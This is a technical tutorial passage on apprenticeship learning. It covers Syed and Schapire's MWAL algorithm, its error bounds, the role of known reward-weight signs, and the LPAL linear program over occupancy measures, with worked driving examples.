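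For the car, with two features and 100 rounds, R is 4.99, although the actual shortfall was 0 in the symmetric version and 0.43 in the asymmetric version. A user can get a better estimate from the run itself, because the learner's margin in any round is an upper limit on v* and the smallest gain of the final mixture is a lower limit. In the asymmetric version, these limits are 2.43 and 2 after 100 rounds, so the user would know that the policy was at most 0.43 from the best possible.

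### The full theorem and its errors

In practice the planner stops early, the feature expectations are estimates, and the expert's demonstrations are finite in number and length. Syed and Schapire's theorem covers all of this. It states that with probability at least 1−δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε,

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²)

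and

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1−γ))²,

where

ε′ ≤ (ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1−γ)))/3.

The total error ε is a budget, and the last line shows what has to come out of it:

- ε_P is the planning error. The policy in each round may be worse than the optimal one for the current weights by up to ε_P, which lowers the average margin in the best-response step by the same amount.
- ε_F is the largest error in any feature expectation the algorithm computes for its own policies. It counts twice, because the proof switches from true to estimated values before it applies the regret bound and switches back afterwards.
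- ε_H comes from cutting the demonstrations off after H steps, where H is at least (1/(1−γ)) ln(1/(ε_H(1−γ))). With γ = 0.9, 47 steps keep it at 0.1. It also counts twice, because the estimate of the expert's feature expectations affects both the game value and the final margin.
- ε_R is the representation error, the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the features. The learner can suffer it at every step, which adds up to ε_R/(1−γ), and the same applies to the expert's value.
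- The remainder is divided into three parts of size ε′. One pays for the regret, and the other two pay for estimating the expert's feature expectations from m demonstrations.

With γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the formula gives about 1,040 rounds for ten features and about 3,110 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many features only triples the number of rounds. But ε is at least 3ε′, so these figures correspond to a total error of 3 or more in a problem where no policy has a value above 10. If ε_P, ε_F and ε_H are all 0.1 and ε_R is 0.01, the total error is 3.7. The representation error, ε_R, contributes 0.2 of that because it recurs at every step. In the car example v* is 3, so a total error of 3 guarantees only that the learner will do at least as well as the expert. Reducing the total error to 1 takes nine times as many rounds, even if the other errors are zero.

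The constant in the bound on T is also too small for the proof in Syed's thesis. The proof divides by 1−γ when it converts the regret back to the original units, but it omits the factor of 4 from the rescaling. With that factor restored, 1,040 rounds with ten features limit the regret to 2.75 rather than 1, and limiting it to 1 takes about 7,550 rounds. Multiplying the published number of rounds by 16 is always enough. The number of rounds still grows only with the logarithm of k, which is the theorem's most important feature.

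### Rounds and demonstrations compared with the projection algorithm

Each round of MWAL requires the same two time-consuming computations as a round of the projection algorithm, so their running times differ mainly because of the number of rounds. The table gives the number of rounds that each proof requires for a total error of 1. It assumes γ = 0.9, exact planning and known expert feature expectations, so all of MWAL's allowed error can come from regret. The Blackwell algorithm is the simpler feature-matching method from Syed's thesis.

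| Features | Projection | Blackwell | MWAL, published constant | MWAL, corrected constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,900 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 7,550 |
| 1,000 | 1,150,000 | 100,000 | 3,110 | 22,700 |

Syed and Schapire describe their results as a strict improvement on Abbeel and Ng's. For many features, MWAL's bound on the number of rounds is much lower with either constant, but for ten features the corrected bound gives MWAL no advantage. These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithms may need far fewer rounds in practice.

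The projection algorithm's iteration count grows faster with k because the algorithm has to reduce a Euclidean distance to the expert, and the square of that distance can start as large as k/(1−γ)². MWAL starts with a weight of 1/k on every feature and may have to move nearly all of the weight to one of them. Because it updates weights by multiplication, increasing one by a factor of k takes a number of steps that grows with ln k.

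MWAL also needs less computation after the last round, because it gives every policy the same probability, whereas the projection algorithm solves a quadratic program to find its probabilities. Syed and Schapire add that fewer rounds mean fewer policies in the final mixture. That benefit is less certain, because the projection algorithm can reduce its mixture to k + 1 policies.

Syed and Schapire do not claim that their algorithm needs fewer demonstrations than the projection algorithm, although their bound can look much smaller. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the new bound is about 1,200 for ε′ = 1, compared with about 12,000 for the projection algorithm at ε = 1. But a total error of 1 requires ε′ to be a third or less, which raises the new bound to about 10,800. The projection algorithm's bound also has an extra factor of k, which matters when there are many features, but this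 factor comes from the older analysis rather than the algorithm. The reward weights add up to at most 1, so an error of ε′ in each of the expert's feature expectations changes the value of the expert's policy by at most ε′, however many features there are. This reasoning applies to both algorithms. Syed and Schapire say they believe their analysis covers the projection algorithm too, citing a personal communication from Abbeel.

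### When the transitions are unknown

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how likely each next state is after each action. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to do without this knowledge, adapting an idea from Kearns and Singh's work on exploration in reinforcement learning. The demonstrations have to record the expert's actions as well as the states. The learner then proceeds as follows:

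1. Find the state-action pairs that the expert visits most often.
2. For these pairs, estimate the transition probabilities from how often each next state followed.
3. For every other pair, assume that the action leads to an artificial "dead state".
4. Run MWAL in the resulting model.

The model is deliberately pessimistic. If the dead state has the lowest possible value on every feature, the learner has no reason to try actions whose consequences it cannot predict. The expert's policy still has almost the same value in the model as in reality, because the expert rarely uses the state-action pairs that lead to the dead state. A policy that does well in the model should also do well in reality.

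The number of demonstrations is of order

(|S|³|A|/ε³) ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ),

and a pair counts as frequently visited after a number of visits of order (|S|²/ε²) ln(|S|³|A|/ε). When the transitions are known, the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. Here, doubling the number of states multiplies the main term by more than eight, so the method suits only small problems.

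Syed and Schapire state that using the pessimistic model adds only O(ε) to the error in their theorem. This is reasonable for the guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert, but it can't hold in general for the margin v* in the real environment. In the car example, the expert only ever takes c. If the learner doesn't know where a and b lead, the model sends both to the dead state, and the learner copies the expert. The game value is then 0 in the model but 3 in the real environment. A learner that relies on demonstrations alone could improve on the expert only if the expert sometimes tried the better actions.

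### One good policy that the learner cannot identify

A designer may not want to choose a policy at random before every journey. Syed calls mixed policies "quite unnatural" and adds that if the component policies differ greatly, the mixture's behaviour is hard to understand or even describe. Picking one of the T policies and discarding the rest would be simpler.

At least one policy πₜ has a value of at least V(π_E) + v* − ε, because the mixture's value is the average of V(π₁) to V(π_T), and an average cannot be larger than its largest term. Which policy that is depends on the true reward weights. In the car example, the guarantee without errors is a value of 6. If only speed matters, policy a has a value of 10 and b has a value of 2, and if only safety matters, the values are reversed. Under every allowed weight vector, at least one of the two reaches 6, but the expert's demonstrations don't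 show which. Taking the policy from the final round doesn't help here, since round 100 produces b, which falls short of the expert by 1 on speed.

As with the projection algorithm, a person who can recognise good driving could inspect the policies and choose one, which is easy with two policies but laborious with a thousand. Without such a person, the learner has to keep the lottery or combine the policies into a single stationary one. A year later, Syed and colleagues showed how to combine them.

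## Doing better than the expert when the signs of the weights are known (2007)

MWAL guarantees an improvement on the expert only if the game value v* is larger than the error ε, and in many problems v* is 0. v* can be positive because the designer knows the sign of every weight.

### When the game value is positive

If a mixed policy has higher feature expectations than the expert on every feature, it outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are, because no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The game value v* is the largest minimum gain over the expert, across features, that the learner can achieve, so it is positive exactly when such a policy exists. In that case, as Syed and Schapire put it, the learner's policy "to some extent ignores the expert". The learner uses the demonstrations as a floor for each feature and the signs to determine which direction is an improvement.

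By the minimax theorem, v* is also the expert's smallest shortfall from the optimal policy over all allowed weights. In the car example, the expert's action c falls short by 3 when the weights are equal and by more under any other weights, so v* = 3. An expert who took a on three quarters of runs and b on the rest would have feature expectations of (8, 4). This mix is optimal for equal weights, so v* would be 0, and no lottery could raise one feature without lowering the other.

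Beating the expert is therefore possible but not assured. It is assured only if the expert is suboptimal under every allowed weighting, and an expert who is optimal for the true weights always brings v* to 0. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a related condition for learners that estimate the reward function and then plan for it. Such a learner beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimal policy exceeds

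ε_Φ + 2ε_max/(1−γ),

where ε_max is the largest error in the estimated reward of any state and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learner's policy and those of the optimal one. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 contributes 2 to this threshold. Syed and Schapire's learner needs no estimate of the reward, but Brown and colleagues point out what it needs instead: hand-crafted linear features, their correct signs, and a planner that solves an MDP again and again.

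The demonstrations set a floor at their average, so if some are much better than others, a learner can beat the floor and still fall well short of the best ones. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, keep the assumption of known signs but try to beat each demonstration on every feature. Success would guarantee a result no worse than each demonstrator's, even if every demonstrator had different weights. This is often impossible, so their method penalises the learner according to how far it falls short. In a cursor-pointing task, it beat 78% of human demonstrations on every feature, compared with 50% for a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use the same penalty to train neural networks. Their reasoning still depends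 on nonnegative weights. For example, a simulated lunar lander that touches down closer to the pad and rotates less than in a demonstration is acceptable to any demonstrator who dislikes both errors.

### When the designer does not know the signs

A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negation. A positive weight on the negated feature then has the same effect as a negative weight on the original. Syed and Schapire show that if the designer does this for all k features and adds one that is always 0, MWAL can represent every reward function that the projection algorithm allows. The extra features add little computation, since going from 10 features to 21 requires about a third more rounds.

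However, the learner can no longer improve on the expert in those features. Syed proves in the thesis that if feature j is the negation of feature i, every maximin policy matches the expert exactly on both. The proof is short:

1. The learner's gains on the two features, dᵢ and dⱼ, are opposites, so dⱼ = −dᵢ.
2. If dᵢ is not 0, one of the two gains is negative.
3. The adversary can put all the weight on that feature, which makes the learner's worst margin negative.
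4. A maximin policy has a worst margin of v*, which is at least 0, so dᵢ must be 0.

Since the smallest gain can then be no higher than 0, a single such pair is enough to bring v* to 0.

In the car example, negating both features adds two rows to the game matrix:

| | Always a | Always b | Always c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| Safety | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| Minus speed | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus safety | 1 | −7 | 0 |

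If the learner picks a with probability p and b with probability q, it matches the expert's speed only if 7p = q and the expert's safety only if p = 7q. Both conditions hold only when p and q are 0, so the learner always takes c. The half-and-half policy, which previously guaranteed a margin of 3, now has a worst-case margin of −3 because the adversary can penalise speed.

Syed describes two extremes. In the first, there is a single feature of known sign, so a policy's value is its feature expectation and the learner can plan for that feature without an expert. In the second, each state has its own feature and that feature's negation, so every reward function is possible up to scale, and the learner has to match the expert's discounted number of visits to each state.

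Suppose instead that the designer knows that safety is good but not whether speed is. The matrix then has rows for speed, minus speed and safety. The learner must match the expert's average speed, which requires q = 7p, and its gain on safety is then 48p. With p = ⅛ and q = ⅞, the feature expectations are (3, 9), so the learner gains 6 on safety. Its smallest gain is still 0, as it would be if it copied c, so the maximin objective ranks the two policies equally. MWAL never picks c here, because a or b scores higher under any weights that give safety a positive share. Its mixture approaches (3, 9) as the number of rounds grows. Another method could return c and satisfy the same guarantee, which matters for the 2008 linear program.

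### Later descriptions that leave out the signs

When every feature appears with its negation, the learner's smallest gain is the negative of its largest absolute gap from the expert. Maximising the smallest gain is then the same as minimising

maxᵢ |μᵢ(ψ) − μ_E,ᵢ|.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) describes MWAL as a method for minimising a distance of this kind between how often the learner and the expert visit each state-action pair. The adversary in this version can choose weights of either sign. That description fits MWAL with negated features, but it omits the knowledge of the weights' signs that lets the original algorithm outperform the expert. In the car example, the policy at (6, 6) has a gap of 3 on both features and the expert's policy has a gap of 0, so a learner that minimises the gap would choose the expert's policy.

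The broader literature often defines apprenticeship learning as finding the policy with feature expectations closest to the expert's, as Zahavy and colleagues do in their 2019 paper on the Frank-Wolfe method. Two papers from 2016 distinguish between matching the expert and doing better. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) contrasts Abbeel and Ng's weights, which can have either sign, with the nonnegative weights that MWAL and the 2008 linear program use. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) writes the objective of both game-theoretic methods as minimising the largest excess cost on any single feature. An excess cost can be negative, which means that the learner has done better than the expert.

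### The 2007 driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator with three lanes and randomly generated traffic. They gave the car three features:

- The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car and ½ otherwise.
- The off-road feature is 0 when the car is on the grass and ½ otherwise.
- The speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1 for slow, medium or fast driving.

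Higher values are better for all three, so the features encode that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad, but not how much speed is worth a collision.

The two algorithms learned from two experts. The fast expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the bad expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and steered off the road. The last row shows MWAL without any demonstrations.

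| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts. MWAL cut the fast expert's collisions by more than half, but its car still hit another every two seconds. The last two rows show that it was possible to drive at medium speed without hitting anyone. MWAL could not choose such a policy after watching the fast expert, because that expert already had the highest possible value of the speed feature. Any slower policy has a negative gain on speed, and the adversary could put all the weight on that feature.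 As Syed explains, the learner therefore stays at top speed and avoids collisions as well as it can.

The game value in this case is 0, since no policy can improve on the expert's speed. The expert's policy would also have satisfied the guarantee, so the theorem doesn't explain the drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions. This drop is an improvement under the true weights if collisions have any weight, but the learner had no guarantee of achieving it.

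MWAL's policy drives faster than the bad expert, never hits another car and stays on the road. It does better on all three features, so it is better under every allowed weighting. Its entries in the table match those of the policy that MWAL learned without an expert. The improvement therefore came from the signs the designer gave the weights, and the demonstrations had no visible effect.

Some methods try to get similar information without asking the designer. Brown and colleagues train a network to copy the demonstrator, add increasing amounts of noise to its actions, and assume that more noise makes the behaviour worse. Features that become more common as the noise increases then probably lower the reward. The assumption would fail for the bad driver, because a car that steers at random should hit fewer cars than one that aims at them. Their method could then learn that collisions are good,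 whereas the signs given to MWAL do not depend on the quality of the demonstrations.

The experiment clearly illustrates the theory but is weak evidence about real driving. Syed and Schapire call the simulator a toy environment. They chose two extreme experts and reported one set of figures for each, with no measure of variation. Syed's later experiments in the same simulator compare MWAL with the linear program.

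### Learning without an expert

To run MWAL without demonstrations, the user sets the expert's feature expectations to 0. The algorithm then looks for the policy that achieves

v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·μ(ψ).

This v* is a value rather than a margin over an expert. The guarantee becomes V(ψ) ≥ v* − ε, without the errors that came from the number and length of the demonstrations.

In the car example, this version again picks a and b equally often, which is worth 6 under every allowed weighting. Demonstrations of c make no difference because c is equally far behind on both features. Demonstrations would help if the expert always took a. The expert's feature expectations would then be (10, 2), and no policy can exceed 10 on speed, so the full version of MWAL would settle on a. The version without an expert would still return (6, 6) and earn 4 less than the expert if only speed matters.

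In the simulator, the version without an expert drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. Syed's explanation is that a faster car might not avoid all the others, and the adversary could then put all the weight on collisions. This doesn't explain why the car didn't go slower. Slow driving has a speed feature of ½, which is also the value of the collision feature when there are no collisions. A slow car that had no collisions and stayed on the road would therefore have had the same worst-case value as the medium-speed one.

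That tie depends on the numbers the designer assigned to the three speeds, because without an expert the adversary compares the raw totals. With an expert, a constant added to a feature cancels when the expert's total is subtracted. Syed also examines how the units of the features affect the learned policy when there is an expert, which matters for the later comparison of the two algorithms.

### If one sign is wrong

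Suppose the car is carrying an injured passenger whom fast driving would harm, but the designer has entered speed as a good feature. MWAL still picks a and b equally often and reaches (6, 6), with a computed game value of 3. If the true weights are −¾ on speed and ¼ on safety, the learner's policy is worth −3 and the expert's −1.5. If only speed matters, they are worth −6 and −3, so the learner does 3 worse than the expert instead of at least 3 better, as it was supposed to.

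With the correct sign, the best policy would have been to take b every time, which is slower than the expert (a speed total of 2 rather than 3) and safer (a safety total of 10 rather than 3). The game value would have been 1. The mistake therefore made the guarantee look stronger, and the designer could not detect it from the algorithm's output. The expert's slow driving can't correct the error, because the algorithm treats low speed as a fault to improve on. The loss can exceed v*, since the learner's gain on the wrongly signed feature can be much larger than its smallest gain.

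Syed and Schapire recommend including both versions of any feature whose sign is uncertain. If the designer had done this for speed, MWAL would have approached (3, 9), as in the case above. That policy is worth −3 if speed is harmful and nothing else matters, the same as the expert's. If speed is good and has the same weight as safety, it is worth 6, the same as the half-and-half policy. If speed is good and matters more than safety, (3, 9) is worth less than the half-and-half policy. For example, if speed is good and nothing else matters, (3, 9) is worth 3 and the half-and-half policy is worth 6.

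Some quantities have no single sign. Abbeel and Ng's list for highway driving included a reasonable speed and a safe following distance, but speed and distance can each be too high or too low. The designer would have to replace such a quantity with features that do have a sign, such as one that records whether the distance is within a safe range. But choosing the range requires some of the judgment about trade-offs that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

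### If a feature is missing

Suppose that passengers also care about a smooth ride, which the designer has left out. Action c has a smoothness feature of 1, and a and b have 0. The true weights are ¼ on speed, ¼ on safety and ½ on smoothness. Always taking c is worth ¼·3 + ¼·3 + ½·10 = 6.5. The learner has only the speed and safety features, so it picks a and b equally often, which is worth 3.

The full MWAL theorem accounts for this through the representation error ε_R, which is 0.35 per step here. The theorem subtracts 2ε_R/(1−γ) = 7, so the guaranteed value is 6.5 + 3 − 7 = 2.5. The bound is correct, but the learner can satisfy it while doing far worse than the expert. A designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot calculate ε_R, so cannot tell from v* alone whether the learner will do better or worse than the expert.

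If the designer had included smoothness, any lottery that gave a or b a positive probability would have done worse than the expert on that feature. The game value would have been 0, and the learner would have copied c. The demonstrations set a minimum only for the features on the designer's list. A learner that knows the signs has a reason to depart from the expert's behaviour, and it can then do worse on features the list leaves out. In a related criticism, Ho and Ermon say that the sets of reward functions used by the projection algorithm, MWAL and the linear program are often too restrictive unless the designer chooses the features very carefully.

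Matching the expert would have avoided the loss in this example, because only c has the expert's totals for speed and safety, but matching does not always prevent a loss. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 before the weights are rescaled. The agent is equally likely to start in any cell, and the learner can observe only whether the agent is in the middle one. The expert moves right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of ¾ per step. A policy that moves left and alternates between the first two cells visits the middle cell equally often but earns an average of −¾ per step. A learner that matches only the feature it can observe might choose either policy.

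Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call teaching risk. They scale the true weight vector to length 1 and take the length of the part the learner can't see. The risk is 1, the highest possible value, in the five-cell example and about 0.82 in the smoothness example. If a learner matches the expert on everything it can see, the difference in their true values is at most the teaching risk times the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. Haug and colleagues propose that the expert reduce the risk by telling the learner about the most important missing features, one at a time. To do so, the expert must know the true weights and the features the learner already has.

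## The linear program that returns one stationary policy (2008)

MWAL's random draw of a policy is awkward to use because nobody knows beforehand whether the car in the example will always take a or always take b. A single stationary policy would give the car the same rule on every run.

Syed and colleagues showed how to turn any mixed policy into a stationary policy that has the same value under every reward function. The same idea led them to a linear program that finds a maximin policy directly, with no rounds of play. In both results, they describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair rather than by its action probabilities.

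### Counting visits

The occupancy measure x of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. A visit at step t therefore counts as γᵗ. The agent takes one action at every step, so the entries of x add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In the one-state car example, the policy that always takes c has the occupancy measure (0, 0, 10).

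To compute the policy's value or feature expectations, multiply each pair's reward or feature by its visits and add up:

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) x(s, a) and μᵢ(π) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a).

Both are linear in x but usually not in the action probabilities, because changing what the agent does in one state also changes how often it reaches the others. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) notes that averaging the occupancy measures of several policies averages their values, but averaging their action probabilities generally does not.

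An arbitrary list of nonnegative numbers is unlikely to be an occupancy measure, since an agent can't act in a state more often than it arrives there. Write α(s) for the probability of starting in state s and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Every visit to s either happens at the first step or follows a visit to some pair (s′, a′) one step earlier, and the later visit counts γ times as much as the earlier one. So

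Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). These are the Bellman flow constraints. They resemble the equations for water in a network of pipes, except that a fraction 1−γ of the flow leaks away at each step. They involve neither the rewards nor the expert.

The vectors that satisfy these constraints form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region like a cube or pyramid but usually with many more dimensions. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) describe ordinary reward maximisation as a linear program over this region. They add that when a neural network represents the policy, the occupancy measure depends on the network's parameters in a highly non-convex way, so the problem is no longer this simple.

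### Why every feasible vector is a policy

The argument above shows that the occupancy measure of any stationary policy satisfies the flow constraints. The linear program also relies on the converse. If x satisfies the constraints, then x is the occupancy measure of the policy

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b),

which takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to the state. Syed and colleagues prove this in three steps.

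**Existence.** The occupancy measure of π, call it y, satisfies a more detailed version of the flow constraints, with one equation for each pair:

y(s, a) = π(a | s) [α(s) + γ Σ y(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)].

The bracket is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and π divides those visits among the actions.

**The given vector x solves the same equations.** By the definition of π, x(s, a) equals π(a | s) times the sum of x over the actions in s. By the flow constraint for s, this sum equals the bracketed expression with x in place of y.

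**Uniqueness.** Both x and y solve these |S||A| linear equations, so they are equal if the equations have only one solution. Move all the unknowns to the left and look at the column of coefficients for the pair (s′, a′). Its diagonal entry is

1 − γ P(s′ | s′, a′) π(a′ | s′),

and the absolute values of its other entries add up to

γ − γ P(s′ | s′, a′) π(a′ | s′).

In every column, the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries by exactly 1−γ, so the matrix is strictly diagonally dominant and therefore invertible. Uniqueness also follows directly from discounting. If two solutions differed by some vector d, then d would equal γ times the result of moving d one step through the MDP. A step cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of d's entries, so that sum would be at most γ times itself. Because γ < 1, the sum must be 0, and the two solutions are identical.

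The formula for π fails in a state with no visits, where it divides 0 by 0. The agent never reaches such a state if the model is correct, so the choice of action there doesn't matter, and Zahavy and colleagues give all actions equal probability. A designer might still want a sensible action in those states in case the model is wrong about which states the agent can reach.

An equivalent theorem was already in the literature, but Syed and colleagues gave a shorter and more direct proof. Syed remarks in the thesis that the proof does not use linear programming duality, even though textbooks usually introduce these constraints as the dual of another program.

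### Averaging visits instead of action probabilities

The flow constraints are linear, so a weighted average of vectors that satisfy them also satisfies them. Suppose a mixed policy picks πⱼ with probability λⱼ, and let xⱼ be the occupancy measure of πⱼ. The average Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ is then the occupancy measure of a single stationary policy:

π(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a) / Σ_b Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, b).

Value is linear in x, so this policy has the same value as the lottery for any reward function, and the learner doesn't need to know the true one.

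Averaging the action probabilities in each state would give a different policy. Consider an agent that starts in state 1, with γ = 0.9. One policy stays in state 1 forever, and the other moves immediately to state 2 and stays there. The mixed policy picks each with probability ½.

| | Stay in state 1 | Leave state 1 | Remain in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second policy | 0 | 1 | 9 |
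| Average | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The average has 5.5 discounted visits to state 1, and the agent leaves on 0.5 of them. The equivalent stationary policy therefore leaves state 1 with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step. An agent that left with probability ½ would make only about 1.8 discounted visits.

The probability is so low because the first policy makes 10 of the two policies' 11 visits to state 1, so its behaviour there gets 10/11 of the weight. In general, the formula weights each policy's behaviour in a state by how often that policy visits it.

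The probability of leaving also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the average occupancies are 50, 0.5 and 49.5, and the agent leaves with probability 1/101 at each step. For any discount factor, the stationary agent eventually leaves state 1, while half of the agents that follow the lottery never do.

The two policies therefore have the same expected discounted totals but can differ greatly on a single run. If state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives none, the lottery's return is either 10 or 1. Both policies average 5.5, but the standard deviation is about 2.8 for the stationary policy and 4.5 for the lottery. The difference is larger in the car example. If the car chooses between a and b with equal probability at every step, its speed total averages 6 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with a standard deviation of 4 for the lottery.

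In 2003, McMahan and colleagues used the equivalence between randomised policies and lotteries over deterministic ones, citing a textbook. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies when finite lotteries over deterministic policies are enough in more general models, which may have infinitely many states.

### MWAL-Dual

The conversion requires the occupancy measure of every policy in the mixture. Syed and colleagues obtain it by changing how MWAL plans. When the reward R is known, an optimal policy is a solution of the linear program

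maximise Σ R(s, a) x(s, a) subject to the Bellman flow constraints.

Most treatments of planning start with another linear program, which has one variable for the value of each state. The program over x is its dual, so Syed and colleagues call their version of the algorithm MWAL-Dual. It works as follows:

1. In each round, solve the linear program for the reward w·φ, which gives the occupancy measure xₜ of an optimal policy.
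2. Compute the policy's feature expectations by multiplying the features by xₜ and adding up.
3. Update the reward weights as in MWAL.
4. After T rounds, average the vectors xₜ and return the stationary policy that corresponds to the average.

The final policy has the same value as MWAL's lottery, so it has the same guarantee. In the symmetric car example, the average vector after 100 rounds is (5, 5, 0), and the policy takes a or b, each with probability ½, at every step. The program can keep a running total of the vectors, so it doesn't have to store 100 policies.

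Syed and colleagues point out that any mixture of policies, including the one from the projection algorithm, can be converted to a stationary policy if the occupancy measures of its policies can be computed. Computing them does not require a linear-programming solver. For a fixed policy, the expected visits to each state solve a system of |S| linear equations, and multiplying them by the action probabilities gives the occupancy measure x. MWAL could therefore plan by value iteration or policy iteration and still return a stationary policy, by solving one such system for each distinct policy.

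### LPAL: one program instead of many rounds

The flow constraints describe every stationary policy, so the maximin problem itself can be written as a linear program. Syed and colleagues call the resulting algorithm LPAL, for Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning. Given estimates μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations, it solves

maximise B over B and x

subject to

B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂_E,ᵢ for every feature i,

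Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The right-hand side of the first constraint is the learner's gain over the expert on feature i. B can't exceed any of the k gains, so the largest possible B for a given x is the smallest gain. Maximising over x as well gives the maximin objective. LPAL then returns the policy π(a | s) = x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). (The 2008 paper writes Rⁱ for the features and Vⁱ for the feature expectations.)

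The program has |S||A| + 1 variables. Abbeel and Ng's grid world has 16,384 cells, four actions and 64 features, so the program for it has 65,537 variables, 16,384 flow equations and 64 feature constraints. The standard program for the matrix game was far too large to store for this grid world.

The guarantee follows from the correspondence between vectors and policies. Suppose each estimate of the expert's feature expectations is within ε of the true value.

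1. Some stationary policy achieves the game value v*. Its occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints, and its gain over the estimated expert is at least v* − ε on every feature. The solver can therefore make B at least v* − ε.
2. The vector x that the solver returns is the occupancy measure of the returned policy π_A, so the sums in the feature constraints are that policy's true feature expectations.
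3. On every feature, μᵢ(π_A) ≥ μ̂_E,ᵢ + B ≥ (μ_E,ᵢ − ε) + (v* − ε).
4. The true weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the same margin holds for the weighted sum: V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε.

LPAL has no rounds, so its guarantee does not include the regret term that appears in MWAL's. A solver stops at finite precision, and Syed's version of the theorem subtracts the resulting error. The bound Syed quotes on a typical solver's computation grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so each extra digit adds about the same amount of computation.

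The car example has one state, and its flow constraint is

x_a + x_b + x_c = 1 + 0.9(x_a + x_b + x_c),

which means that the three numbers add up to 10. The expert's feature expectations are (3, 3), so the feature constraints are

B ≤ x_a + 0.2x_b + 0.3x_c − 3 (speed),

B ≤ 0.2x_a + x_b + 0.3x_c − 3 (safety).

Adding the two bounds on B gives 2B ≤ 1.2(x_a + x_b) + 0.6x_c − 6. Since x_a + x_b = 10 − x_c, the right-hand side is 6 − 0.6x_c, so B is at most 3. It reaches 3 only if x_c = 0 and the two gains are equal, which requires x_a = x_b = 5. The resulting policy takes a and b with probability ½ each at every step.

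In the asymmetric version, where b has a safety feature of 0.8, the solution is x_a = 30/7, x_b = 40/7 and B = 17/7 ≈ 2.43. MWAL's policy after 1,000 rounds guaranteed 2.29.

LPAL's policy may still be random in some states, as it is here. But a linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. Counting the constraints shows that the policy at such a corner is random in at most k − 1 of the states it visits. With three features and a million states, that is at most two states. Some solvers may instead return a point between several optimal corners, where the policy can be random in many more states.

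### What the other half of the program means

Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. LPAL's program has two kinds of constraint, so its dual has two kinds of variable. Call them wᵢ for the feature constraints and v(s) for the flow constraints. The dual is

minimise Σ α(s) v(s) − Σ wᵢ μ_E,ᵢ over v and w

subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every pair (s, a),

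wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

The variables w are the adversary's reward weights. For fixed weights, the smallest v that satisfies the inequalities is the optimal value function, which gives the most an agent can earn under the reward w·φ from each starting state. The objective is then the optimal value under w minus the expert's value under w. Solving the dual therefore finds the weights that minimize this difference, as in the version of the game where the adversary moves first. The primal and dual have the same optimal value, v*.

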